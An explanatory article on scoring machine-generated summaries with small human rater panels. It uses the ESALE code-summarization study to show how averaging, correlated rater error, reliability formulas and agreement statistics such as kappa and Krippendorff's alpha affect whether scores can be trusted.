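# Human evaluation of machine-generated text with few raters: averaging scores and the threats to fairness that remain

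## How do people score machine-generated summaries?

Computer programs now write summaries of news stories, research papers, laws, recorded talks and software. To find out whether a new program writes better summaries than an old one, researchers often ask a few people to read summaries from each program and score each one, then compare the average scores. Many researchers call this procedure the gold standard and also use it to check cheaper methods.

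The *system* is the program or method that produced a text, and the *source* is the article or piece of code that it summarized. A *rater* is a person who scores the texts (papers also say annotator, evaluator or judge). A *panel* is the group of raters whose scores researchers average.

### Why researchers ask people

Automatic scoring costs almost nothing. The best-known measures compare a generated summary with a *reference summary*, which a person wrote for the same source. BLEU counts the short runs of words that the two texts share and penalizes a generated text that is shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order. Evtikhiev and Sokolov (2022), in *Out of the BLEU*, a study of measures for machine-written code, note that BLEU came from machine translation, where researchers had checked it against human judgement.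 The evidence is weaker for other tasks, and van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019), in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*, cite repeated findings that such measures do not correlate with human scores.

*Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* (Mastropaolo and Di Penta, 2023) gives two reasons why overlap with a reference is a misleading way to score code summaries. The reference is usually a comment that a developer left in the code, and it may be poor or out of date. A generated summary may also mean the same thing as the reference but use different words.

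A measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference can score a wrong summary above a correct one. *ESALE* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) includes a Java method that looks up the backup partitions belonging to a given node. Its developer described it as "get backup partitions for specified node id", and one system wrote "get all partitions for specified node id". The system's summary matches six of the reference's seven words, but "all" is wrong. A person might have written "fetch the backup partitions belonging to the given node", which is correct but shares only three words with the reference. It would score lower, although a programmer who read the code would prefer it.

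### Criteria, scales and averages

Asking a rater whether a summary is "good" mixes several questions together, so researchers usually split quality into *criteria* and have raters score each one separately. Common criteria include fluency, informativeness (how much of the source's content the summary includes), and faithfulness (whether it stays true to the source).

Whether human or machine summaries come out better can depend on how much weight a reader gives each criterion. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared summaries by people with summaries by five AI models, using scores from 1 to 5. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than the OpenAI and Anthropic models on coherence.

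Researchers have not settled on a common list of criteria. When van der Lee and colleagues reviewed the papers from two 2018 venues for language-generation research, they counted fluency 13 times, naturalness 8 times, and 25 other criteria only once each. Some researchers treat naturalness and fluency as the same thing and others do not, so two studies that appear to measure the same quality may have asked their raters different questions.

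Scales vary too. In the same survey, the five-point scale was the most common, with 14 uses, followed by asking raters which of several texts they preferred, with 10. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people judged longer machine-written texts. Of these papers, 26% used yes-or-no judgements, 22% pairwise comparisons, 22% labelled agreement scales and 21% numeric scales.

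When raters do give numbers, researchers average them in two steps. Suppose five raters score one summary 3, 2, 3, 4 and 2 for informativeness. The average, 2.8, is the summary's *text score*. The average of the text scores for all the summaries a system wrote is its *system score*. Papers usually print only the system scores, one per criterion, and readers compare those.

### One study in full: ESALE

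ESALE is a system that describes a piece of code in one sentence. Fang and colleagues built it from UniXcoder, a model that other researchers had trained on large amounts of source code. They took the part of UniXcoder that reads code and trained it further on three tasks meant to link code with the words that describe it. They then compared ESALE with UniXcoder and with SiT, which had no such general training beforehand. Because ESALE is built from UniXcoder, the difference between those two should be modest.

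ESALE beat the other systems on the automatic measures, but those measures mainly capture similarity of wording, so Fang and colleagues also asked ten volunteers to score the summaries. Each volunteer had more than three years of programming experience and excellent English. The researchers drew 100 code snippets at random from two standard test collections, 50 in Java and 50 in Python. Three systems summarized each snippet, producing 300 summaries.

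The volunteers scored every summary from 0 to 4 on four criteria:

- similarity, meaning closeness to the reference summary;
- naturalness, meaning grammar and fluency;
- informativeness, meaning how much content the summary carries over from the code, leaving fluency aside;
- relevance, meaning how far the summary bears on the code at all.

Similarity, one of the four criteria, again depends on the reference summary. Human raters can recognize a paraphrase, which removes one of the two objections to automatic measures. The other still applies, because a summary that closely resembles a bad reference comment will score high.

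To limit the work, Fang and colleagues divided the snippets into two groups of 50, each half Java and half Python, and randomly assigned each volunteer one group. Five volunteers scored each summary. They worked from a text file that showed, for each snippet, the code, the developer's reference and three summaries numbered 1 to 3. The numbers did not consistently match particular systems, so volunteers could not use them to tell which summary was ESALE's. Each volunteer gave 600 scores (50 snippets, three summaries, four criteria), and the panel gave 6,000. Each system score in the results is based on 250 of these, five for each of 50 summaries.

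| Criterion | SiT, Java | UniXcoder, Java | ESALE, Java | SiT, Python | UniXcoder, Python | ESALE, Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | 2.06 | 2.35 | 2.50 | 2.01 | 2.46 | 2.58 |
| Naturalness | 3.06 | 3.21 | 3.30 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Informativeness | 2.44 | 2.79 | 2.98 | 2.51 | 2.92 | 3.05 |
| Relevance | 2.34 | 2.68 | 2.89 | 2.24 | 2.70 | 2.84 |
| Average as printed | 2.48 | 2.76 | 2.92 | 2.46 | 2.89 | 2.97 |

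ESALE came first on every criterion in both languages, and SiT was clearly last. The most important comparison is with UniXcoder, which averaged 2.76 to ESALE's 2.92 on the Java data and 2.89 to ESALE's 2.97 on the Python data. The 2.89 looks like a mistake, because UniXcoder's four Python scores average 2.86, which also fits the 3.67% improvement that Fang and colleagues report for ESALE.

Either way, the margins are small. A lead of 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 4 is equivalent to raising roughly one score in six by one point, with all other scores identical. The lead also varies by criterion. On the Java data, it is 0.21 for relevance and 0.09 for naturalness. On the Python data, the two systems differ by only 0.03 in naturalness, which was not statistically significant in the study's own test. All three systems already write grammatical English, which leaves little room for one to score much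 higher on naturalness.

### The caveat about fairness

Software engineering papers usually include a section on "threats to validity", where researchers list what could undermine their results. The first threat in the ESALE paper is that "we cannot guarantee that the scores of human evaluation are fair". Fang and colleagues do not say what kind of unfairness they mean. One volunteer might mark everything down, another might happen to like one system's style, or the whole panel might overlook the same mistakes.

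They respond in two ways. First, five people scored each summary, and the final result is the mean of their scores. Second, they point to the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. It stayed below 0.7 for every system, and the highest value was 0.69, for SiT's relevance scores on the Python data. They take this as a sign that the scores are similarly concentrated, although scores can be close together and still be wrong.

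Other researchers working on code summarization give nearly the same account. *CoCoSum* (2021) identifies the threat that different evaluators may score the same sample with different biases, and addresses it by explaining the meaning of each score to the raters beforehand and averaging four raters' scores per summary. Its standard deviations ran from 1.02 to 1.31, which the paper describes as "very small", though they are well above ESALE's. *An Extractive-and-Abstractive Framework for Source Code Summarization* (2022) uses the same four criteria as ESALE and also averages scores from several evaluators "to alleviate the subjectivity of human evaluation".

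Outside this area of research, Mei and colleagues found that only 19% of the papers they read discussed any limitation of the human evaluation. The ESALE paper acknowledges one, though in a single sentence, and its design is more careful than many, with blind presentation and five raters per summary. That makes it a fair test of how much averaging scores can help.

### How many raters are usual

"Number of raters" can mean how many people scored each text or how many took part altogether. In ESALE, five people scored each text and ten took part. Steen and Markert (2021) show in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* that the two numbers can differ widely. If 100 summaries received three scores each, the same three people may have given all the scores, or 300 people may have given one each.

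Steen and Markert surveyed 105 papers from 2017 to 2019 that introduced a new system for summarizing documents. Of these, 58 included a new human comparison of systems, with 95 separate studies in total. The number of raters per summary was as follows:

| Raters per summary | Studies |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 or 3 | 30 |
| 4 or 5 | 27 |
| 6 to 10 | 5 |
| Not stated | 28 |

Of the 67 studies that reported how many raters scored each summary, 57 (85%) used two to five, and only five used more. Researchers did not report the total size of the panel in 58 of the 95 studies. Among the rest, 25 panels had at most five people, three had six to ten, and nine had more.

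Surveys of other kinds of text have found similar results. Among the 2018 papers, van der Lee and colleagues found a median of four raters, though only 55% of the papers gave a number. They also noticed two styles of study, with one to four experts as raters in 14 papers and 10 to 60 ordinary readers in 13.

The figures from Mei and colleagues are the most recent and are no higher, with a median of three raters. Among the papers that stated a number, 32% had three raters and 20% had two, while 23% of all the papers gave no number. This survey counted raters per study, not scores per text, so its median is not exactly comparable with the table above. Missing details are a wider problem. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined 2,667 annotation tasks in papers from 2018 to 2025 and found that researchers described the procedure less fully when people evaluated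 a model's output than when people built a dataset.

Some studies use larger, better-screened panels, though a larger panel does not always mean more scores per text. Liu and colleagues tested 787 candidates on 20 sources, each with six summaries that an expert had already scored, and admitted the 167 whose scores tracked the experts' closely enough on every criterion. Only three of them scored each sample. Like Fang and colleagues, they hid the identity of the systems and shuffled the order of the summaries. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAVEL*, trained 36 experts with a background in writing to score AI-written texts from 1 to 5, with nine texts for each of 200 writing instructions. They used the human scores to check an AI rater, a model that scores texts in place of a person.

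Cost is much of the reason studies use few raters per text, since twice as many raters cost twice as much. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) says that evaluating 100 summaries per model can take up to several weeks and that suitable experts are expensive.

Evtikhiev and Sokolov collected an average of 4.5 scores for each short piece of generated Python code from twelve developers. They considered this too few to judge individual pieces, citing other researchers' argument that a stable text score takes about 15 ratings. They therefore compared systems only across the whole test set, where each average combines scores from many pieces.

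## What does averaging several raters' scores correct, and what does it leave?

When five volunteers score a summary and researchers average the scores, some errors cancel because some volunteers score too high and others too low. The mean is therefore usually closer than a single score to what the summary deserves. But if most of the volunteers make the same mistake, the mean will reflect it, and adding more volunteers who share that mistake will not correct it. Averaging therefore helps less when the volunteers have more of their error in common.

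### The parts of a score

It helps to treat each score as a sum:

score = quality + severity + personal preference + shared bias + chance error

The study is meant to measure quality. *Severity* is a rater's tendency to score low or high regardless of the text. *Personal preference* is a rater's tendency to score one system's texts higher than other raters do, after accounting for severity. A *shared bias* is an error that most raters make in the same direction. *Chance error* is the part of a score that could change if the same person scored the same text on another day, for example because of a lapse of attention or indecision between a 2 and a 3.

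Suppose the faulty summary from the ESALE study, "get all partitions for specified node id", deserves a 2 for relevance. A volunteer who habitually marks low takes off 0.5 but adds 0.3 because they like this system's plain wording. Like most of the panel, they also overlook that "all" is wrong, which adds 1, and chance adds 0.2. The researcher sees only the resulting score of 3.

In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) uses a similar model for hiring panels, peer review and AI evaluation. He separates a bias common to every possible judge from one that only the members of a particular panel share, perhaps because they trained together. A second panel, recruited differently, can expose the first panel's own bias but not the bias common to all judges.

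Some researchers estimate parts of this sum from real scores. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits a model to human ratings of summaries. In this model, the chance of a higher score depends on the summary's quality minus both the rater's severity and the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion. The model has no term for personal preference, so a rater's liking for one system ends up in the unexplained remainder.

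Careful studies have found that raters differ in both severity and preference. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations. Translators who marked the same texts often produced quite different spreads of scores. The researchers attributed this mainly to differences in harshness, since some translators marked errors as major that others marked as minor. For preference, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023) had raters compare the same 100 pairs of summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by an AI model. Overall, the raters liked both equally, but their individual preferences differed so much that their agreement was 0.07, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

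Adding raters affects the parts differently, and so does having every rater score every system:

| Part of the score | As the number of raters grows | In a comparison where every rater scores every system |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | stays | stays |
| Severity | shrinks | cancels |
| Personal preference | shrinks | stays, and shrinks only with more raters |
| Shared bias | stays | cancels only if it lifts every system equally |
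| Chance error | shrinks | stays, and shrinks with more raters or more texts |

Arbuzov makes the same point about leaderboards, where judges who are equally generous to all the models don't change the ranking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on AI ratings of language learners' responses, gives the statistical terms. *Relative error* includes only the parts that change the order of the texts, and *absolute error* also includes the parts that move all scores up or down. The claim that ESALE beats UniXcoder needs a small relative error. A researcher would also need a small absolute error to claim that ESALE's 2.92 beats a 2.8 from another paper with another panel.

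### How much each extra rater helps

Suppose that one rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the scale from 0 to 4, and that the raters' errors are independent, so that knowing one person's error tells you nothing about another's. The variance of an error is the square of its standard deviation, here 0.64. Variances of independent errors add, so the sum of k errors has a variance of k × 0.64. Taking the mean divides the sum by k, which divides the variance by k². That leaves 0.64/k, and its square root is the *standard error* of the mean, the typical distance between the panel's average and the quality of the text:

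standard error = s / √k

Here s is one rater's standard deviation. With s at 0.8, the standard error for five raters is 0.8/√5, or 0.36 points. Because the error falls with the square root of the number of raters, halving it takes four times as many.

Now let the errors correlate, so that when one rater scores a text too high the others tend to as well. Call the correlation between any two raters' errors r. The variance of the sum then has an extra term, rs², for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs of raters. Dividing by k² and tidying up gives:

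variance of the mean = s² × [r + (1 − r)/k]

With r = 0.3 and five raters, the bracket is 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44. Multiplying by 0.64 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.53, compared with 0.36 for independent raters. As k grows, (1 − r)/k approaches zero but r stays the same, so the standard error never falls below 0.8 × √0.3, or 0.44 points.

| Raters | Standard error, independent errors | Standard error, errors correlated at 0.3 | Effective number of raters at 0.3 |
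|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 3.0 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 3.3 |

Each rater's error, with a standard deviation of 0.8, combines a part shared by the whole panel, with a standard deviation of 0.44, and a part specific to that rater, with a standard deviation of 0.67. (The squares add up to 0.64, the square of 0.8.) Averaging reduces only the rater-specific part, so the error of the average can't fall below 0.44.

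The shared part of the error does not show up in the spread of the scores, because an error that all the raters make moves every score together. A researcher who estimates the standard error from the spread of the five scores around their mean therefore measures only the raters' own part, and gets about 0.67/√5, or 0.30, when the true figure is 0.53. This weakens the reassurance that Fang and colleagues drew from their low standard deviations.

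These figures apply to the score of a single text. A system score averages many texts, so chance error almost disappears. If all of the 0.8 were chance, averaging the 250 scores behind each ESALE system score would reduce it to 0.05, well below ESALE's lead of 0.16 over UniXcoder on the Java data. But ten people gave those 250 scores. If their preference for ESALE's wording over UniXcoder's varies with a standard deviation of, say, 0.3 points, the average over ten of them is still uncertain by 0.09, however many summaries each one reads.

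### How many raters a panel is really worth

The last column of the table translates correlated errors into a number of raters. The *effective number of raters* is how many independent raters would give an average as precise as the panel's:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With five raters and r at 0.3, the effective number of raters is 5/2.2, or 2.3. Adding more raters cannot raise this number above 1/r, which is 3.3 here. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to the statistician Leslie Kish's work on survey sampling in 1965, and *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) reaches the same limit of 1/r for equally correlated experts.

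Arbuzov gives an extreme example of twelve evaluators whose training is so similar that their biases correlate at 0.9. Averaging their scores reduces bias only about as much as averaging 1.1 independent evaluators would, but it cuts chance error to 0.29 of one evaluator's. The panel's scores therefore look steady but are almost as biased as a single member's.

For scored texts, r is hard to measure because nobody can observe the errors without knowing the true quality. It is easier to measure when each question has an accepted answer. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine AI models 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The accepted answer was the majority choice of 100 people. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent raters. All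 nine were wrong on 51 of the pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent.

Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters, depending on the dataset. That corresponds to an r of roughly 0.08 to 0.16, lower than the 0.3 in the worked example. The estimate may be too favourable to people, though, because the majority of the human raters defined the right answer, so a mistake that most of them made counted as correct.

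### Reliability and the Spearman-Brown formula

*Reliability* is how far an average score would stay the same with other raters of the same kind. Researchers usually express it as a share between 0 and 1. Let T be the variance of the scores that comes from lasting differences between texts, and E the variance of one rater's individual error. One rater's reliability is then R₁ = T/(T + E). Averaging over k raters leaves T alone and cuts E to E/k, so the reliability of the average is T/(T + E/k). Rewriting that in terms of R₁ gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910:

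Rₖ = kR₁ / (1 + (k − 1)R₁)

In the public SummEval dataset, three experts and five crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) scored each of 1,600 machine-written summaries of news articles from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, estimated one expert's reliability on coherence at 0.559. For the average of three experts' scores, the formula gives a reliability of (3 × 0.559)/(1 + 2 × 0.559) = 0.792.

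| Criterion | One expert | Three experts | One crowd worker | Five crowd workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.559 | 0.792 | 0.493 | 0.829 |
| Consistency | 0.900 | 0.964 | 0.496 | 0.831 |
| Fluency | 0.727 | 0.889 | 0.484 | 0.824 |
| Relevance | 0.453 | 0.713 | 0.480 | 0.822 |

Consistency here means that the summary agrees with the facts in the article. One expert already rates it reliably, and adding two more helps little. For relevance, the same formula shows that it would take eleven experts to reach a reliability of 0.9.

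The panel figures in the table are predictions from the formula. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested such predictions against repeated data. They started from a well-known dataset in which 13 people had rated how similar 353 pairs of words are in meaning. One rating had a reliability of 0.590, and the mean of 13 had 0.950. They then collected two new sets of 13 ratings per pair. The agreement between these sets was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13. Given only two ratings per pair, the Spearman-Brown formula closely predicted how reliability rises as more ratings are averaged. This is good evidence for the arithmetic. However, both repeats used paid workers from the same website, so a bias common to those workers would have raised the agreement between the two sets, and the comparison could not have revealed it.

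A single rater's reliability is often low where taste matters. *CLIN* (2026), a study of creativity in short Persian literary texts, averaged five raters and reached a reliability of only 0.395 for originality and 0.489 for overall creativity. From the second figure, the formula gives a single rater's reliability on creativity as about 0.16, and 21 such raters would be needed to reach 0.8.

The Spearman-Brown formula looks much like the one for the effective number of raters, but it uses R₁, the correlation between two raters' *scores*, which should be high. The effective number uses r, the correlation between their *errors*, which should be low. Raters' scores also correlate when they make the same mistakes. If a whole panel gives extra marks to longer summaries, its members will agree about which texts are best, and that agreement will raise the Spearman-Brown estimate of reliability.

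Suppose the quality of the texts has a standard deviation of 1 point, each rater's error has a standard deviation of 0.8, and the raters' errors correlate at 0.3 because they share a component that varies from text to text. Two raters' scores will then correlate at 0.73, and the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.93 for a panel of five. Yet only 78% of the variance in the panel's averages comes from quality. The 0.93 is the expected correlation with the averages of another panel of the same kind, and it overstates how well the averages measure the quality of the texts.

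### When raters are not interchangeable

These calculations assume that raters are *independent* and *interchangeable*. Interchangeable raters try to measure the same thing and make errors of similar size, so replacing one with another changes the scores only by chance.

Raters who influence each other do not give independent scores. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* cites a 2011 experiment in which people who could see others' estimates gave more similar estimates but not more accurate ones. The SummEval experts scored in two rounds, and in the second they could also see their colleagues' first-round scores. This was meant to correct obvious mistakes, and it may well have done so, but the three final scores were no longer independent. The reliability of a single expert's scores, 0.559, is probably higher than it would have been had the experts worked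 alone.

Even raters who score independently may be aiming at different targets. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to messages about mental health after the same 90-minute training session on the scoring guide. The reliability of a single psychiatrist's scores was 0.269, and that of the three psychiatrists' average was 0.525, as the Spearman-Brown formula predicts. By this measure, the panel behaved like any set of noisy raters whose average becomes more reliable as raters are added.

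One criterion was whether a reply made the limits of the AI clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this criterion, including 163 of the 170 that psychiatrist A scored 4. Interviews suggested that the two applied different standards. C wanted the AI to say outright that it was not a professional, while A was content if the reply did not pose as therapy and suggested seeing a professional. The average of a 4 and a 2 is a 3, which neither psychiatrist would have given. Adding more psychiatrists would make the average more stable, but its value would still depend on the mix of opinions in the profession.

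Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz (2021) object in *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* that "[a]nnotators are not interchangeable". They compared each person's labels with the majority label in existing datasets. For labelling disgust in short texts, 27 of 82 people had very low agreement with the majority, below 0.3 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Some of them may have been careless. In a dataset of positive and negative opinions, though, agreement with the majority also differed by race, averaging 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and the study found no significant difference by gender or politics.

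### Two ways for an average to be unfair

The ESALE paper's worry that its scores may not be "fair" could mean two things.

A result is *unfair to a system* when an error favours another system over it. Riley and colleagues describe the simplest case, in which a particularly lenient rater happens to score most of one system's outputs and raises its average. Differences in severity did not have this effect in ESALE, because each volunteer scored all three systems' summaries of the same code, so a harsh volunteer was harsh on all three. Volunteers' personal preferences could still have favoured one system, as could a bias across the whole panel towards one system's style.

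A result is *unfair to readers* when the average overrides a group who judge the texts differently for reasons of their own. *When the Majority is Wrong* (2023) observes that members of the group targeted by a possibly offensive statement often rate it differently from most other raters. If they make up one-fifth of the panel, their ratings shift the mean slightly but don't change a majority vote. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on data labelling, argues that majority voting silences minority views on questions like toxicity and safety. It recommends keeping the disagreement, for example by letting researchers choose a panel's make-up and see how different groups would judge the same content.

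Adding raters reduces unfairness to a system when that unfairness comes from individual raters' quirks. If the new raters come from the same population as the first, unfairness to readers remains, and it may be harder to notice because the average looks precise.

Unfairness to readers matters more for some criteria of summary quality than for others. Whether a summary contradicts its source usually has a right answer, so a rater who misses a contradiction is mistaken, whatever their background. But what a summary should include depends on the reader. A summary with enough detail for ESALE's volunteers, who are experienced programmers, may confuse a beginner. Their average score is a reasonable measure of quality for experienced programmers, but not necessarily for other readers.

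### Mean, median and majority vote

Researchers can combine scores in other ways. The *median* is the middle score when they line the scores up in order. With numeric scores, a *majority vote* usually means taking the most common score, even if fewer than half of the raters chose it. Suppose five raters give one summary 4, 4, 3, 2 and 0:

| Rule | Result for 4, 4, 3, 2, 0 | Result if the 0 had been a 2 |
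|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |
| Most common score | 4 | tie between 4 and 2 |

The 0 might be a typing error or a harsh rater. It lowers the mean by 0.4 compared with a 2, but leaves the median unchanged. The most common score is the least stable of the three here, since a single changed rating turns a clear 4 into a tie.

Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give two further arguments for the median. The first is that a mean makes sense only if the steps between scores are equal, so that going from 0 to 1 is worth as much as going from 3 to 4. A rating scale rarely guarantees that, and a median needs only an order from worse to better. The second is democratic, because with an odd number of raters the median is the one value that a majority considers not too high and a majority considers not too low. They conclude that the median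 performs better overall than the mean, though they are partly concerned with groups whose members might vote strategically or must judge several linked questions at once.

For small panels on short scales, the median is too coarse to show small differences reliably. Scores of 3, 3, 3, 4 and 4 have a mean of 3.4 and a median of 3. If one rater moves from 3 to 4, the mean rises to 3.6 and the median jumps to 4. With the median, differences as small as ESALE's lead would tend to vanish or turn into whole points. The mean can also be more accurate in practice. *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?* (2020) compared the mean, the median and the most common score of crowd workers' judgements of whether public statements were true. The mean came closest to the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, and the most common score tended to overstate how truthful false statements were.

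The mean, the median and the majority vote cannot correct a bias that raters share, and the last two can make it harder to see. *Averaging Bias* (2026) identifies such a bias in human ratings of summaries: people accept a summary as faithful when most of its sentences are, even if one is not. Suppose four volunteers skim past the wrong word in "get all partitions for specified node id" and give it 4, 4, 4 and 3 for relevance, while the fifth checks the code, notices the mistake and gives it 1. The mean is 3.2, but the median and the most common score are both 4, which hides the only rating that reflects the mistake.

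## Does agreement among raters show that their scores are right?

*Agreement* is how closely raters' scores of the same texts match. Researchers often offer it as evidence that a panel's scores are sound. It is some evidence, because if two raters score a text 4 and 0 on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. But raters can make the same mistake, so agreement does not show that their scores are right. If four volunteers overlook the same wrong word, their scores will match closely, and a fifth who notices it may seem to be the one who is wrong.

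Many studies don't report agreement. Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019), in *Agreement is overrated*, read 135 papers from a decade of language-generation conferences, all with human evaluations for which agreement could be measured. Only 24 reported it, and nine of those used a measure that did not suit their data.

### How researchers measure agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of texts to which two raters give the same score. It flatters them, because some matches are luck. Two people who tossed coins to label summaries "good" or "bad" would match on half of them. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

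kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matches, and p_e is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Suppose two raters label 100 summaries good or bad, each calls 50 of them good, and they match on 80. By chance they would match on 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5 of the summaries, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Fleiss' kappa is a version for more than two raters.

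Plain kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as just as bad as a 0 against a 4. Weighted versions give partial credit for near misses. *Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead, and for numeric scores it usually squares the distance between them:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between scores that different raters gave the same text. D_e is the average squared difference between any two scores in the study, whichever texts they belong to. Kappa and alpha both equal 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff accepts data with an alpha of 0.8 or above, treats data between 0.67 and 0.8 as tentative, and discards anything lower.

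Suppose one volunteer scores four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a harsher volunteer scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Each summary's two scores differ by one point, so D_o is 1. The average squared difference over all 28 pairs among the eight scores is 3.43, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.43, or 0.71. The other measures give very different results for the same scores:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 0% |
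| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | −0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 |
| Correlation | 1.00 |

The correlation is perfect because the two volunteers rank the summaries in the same order, with the same gaps between scores. A reader who sees only "agreement was 0.71" or "the raters' scores correlated perfectly" would not guess that they never gave the same score.

### When nearly every score is high

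Kappa becomes unstable when raters give almost every text the same score. Suppose two raters again match on 80 of 100 summaries, but each calls 90 of them good and they never call the same one bad. Chance agreement is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa falls from 0.6 to (0.80 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = −0.11. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox.

In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), two tax-law experts scored an AI model's account of 28 legal issues from Italian court judgments on a scale from 1 to 5. Most scores were 5.

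| Criterion | Exact agreement | Gwet's AC2 | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal language of the issue | 89.3% | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Generality of the issue | 64.3% | 0.93 | 0.48 |
| Completeness of the summary | 85.7% | 0.97 | 0.08 |
| Form of the summary | 78.6% | 0.98 | −0.11 |

The experts gave the same score least often on generality, yet kappa is far higher for generality than for the form of the summary. The published averages and agreement rates for form fit only one set of counts. One expert gave four 4s, the other gave two, they never gave a 4 to the same summary, and all other scores were 5s. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.81, slightly above the observed 0.79, so kappa is negative.

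*Gwet's AC2* avoids the paradox. It counts near misses as partial agreement, and its estimate of chance agreement falls when scores cluster on one value. For the summary's form, that estimate is about 0.18. Piccioli and colleagues prefer AC2 for this reason, and it describes the scores fairly because the experts never differed by more than one point.

The experts marked down six summaries between them and disagreed about all six, so an AC2 of 0.98 does not show that they could tell a better summary from a worse one. AC2 is a sensible statistic for judging whether experts find the summaries acceptable. The negative kappa is more useful for comparing two systems, because the experts' scores hold almost no shared information about which summaries are better.

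High values are even easier to get on other measures of agreement. Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, had two people score each of 8,617 texts from 1 to 5 and reported agreement of 0.84. Their index compares the variance of the ratings with the largest variance possible under complete disagreement. The scores averaged 4.33, and two raters who each tossed a coin to choose between 4 and 5 for every text would get more than 0.9 on such an index.

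### ESALE's small standard deviations

Fang and colleagues reported none of these measures. As evidence that the scores are fair, they give standard deviations between 0.43 and 0.69, but they do not say which scores these describe.

If volunteers gave whole numbers, the standard deviations cannot describe all 250 scores behind each system score. ESALE's similarity scores on the Java data average 2.50 with a standard deviation of 0.48, but whole numbers that average 2.5 have a standard deviation of at least 0.5, which occurs when half are 2s and half are 3s.

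The standard deviations could instead describe the 50 text scores, each an average of five people's scores. A small spread would then mean that a system's summaries received similar averages, not that the raters agreed. If volunteers picked whole numbers from 0 to 4 at random, their single scores would have a standard deviation of 1.41, and averages of five would have one of 1.41/√5, or 0.63. That is within the range Fang and colleagues present as reassuring. The ESALE scores are not random, because random scoring would have given all three systems about 2.0, and the real volunteers clearly separated SiT from the other two. But the standard deviations cannot show this. If some summaries are much better than others, even a panel in perfect agreement would produce a large spread.

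Finally, the figures could be the spread among the five volunteers who scored each summary, averaged over the summaries. They would measure agreement only in this case.

The argument seems to have become a convention in this field. *An Extractive-and-Abstractive Framework for Source Code Summarization* and *EditSum* (2023) make it in almost the same words, and *EditSum* used only two volunteers per summary. The ESALE researchers already had the data to calculate alpha, since five people scored every summary.

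### Two consistent panels that did not match

Even a good alpha would not show that the panel measured the right thing. The clearest evidence comes from Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020). *SummEval* collected the expert and crowd scores behind the reliability table in the previous section. The 1,600 summaries came from 16 systems, each of which summarized the same 100 randomly chosen articles. The three experts had written papers or a thesis on summarization. The crowd workers followed the same instructions as the experts. They needed at least 10,000 approved tasks and a 97% approval rate, and they earned about 12 dollars an hour.

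Working alone, the crowd workers reached an alpha of 0.49 and the experts 0.41, so a researcher who chose a panel by agreement would have chosen the crowd workers.

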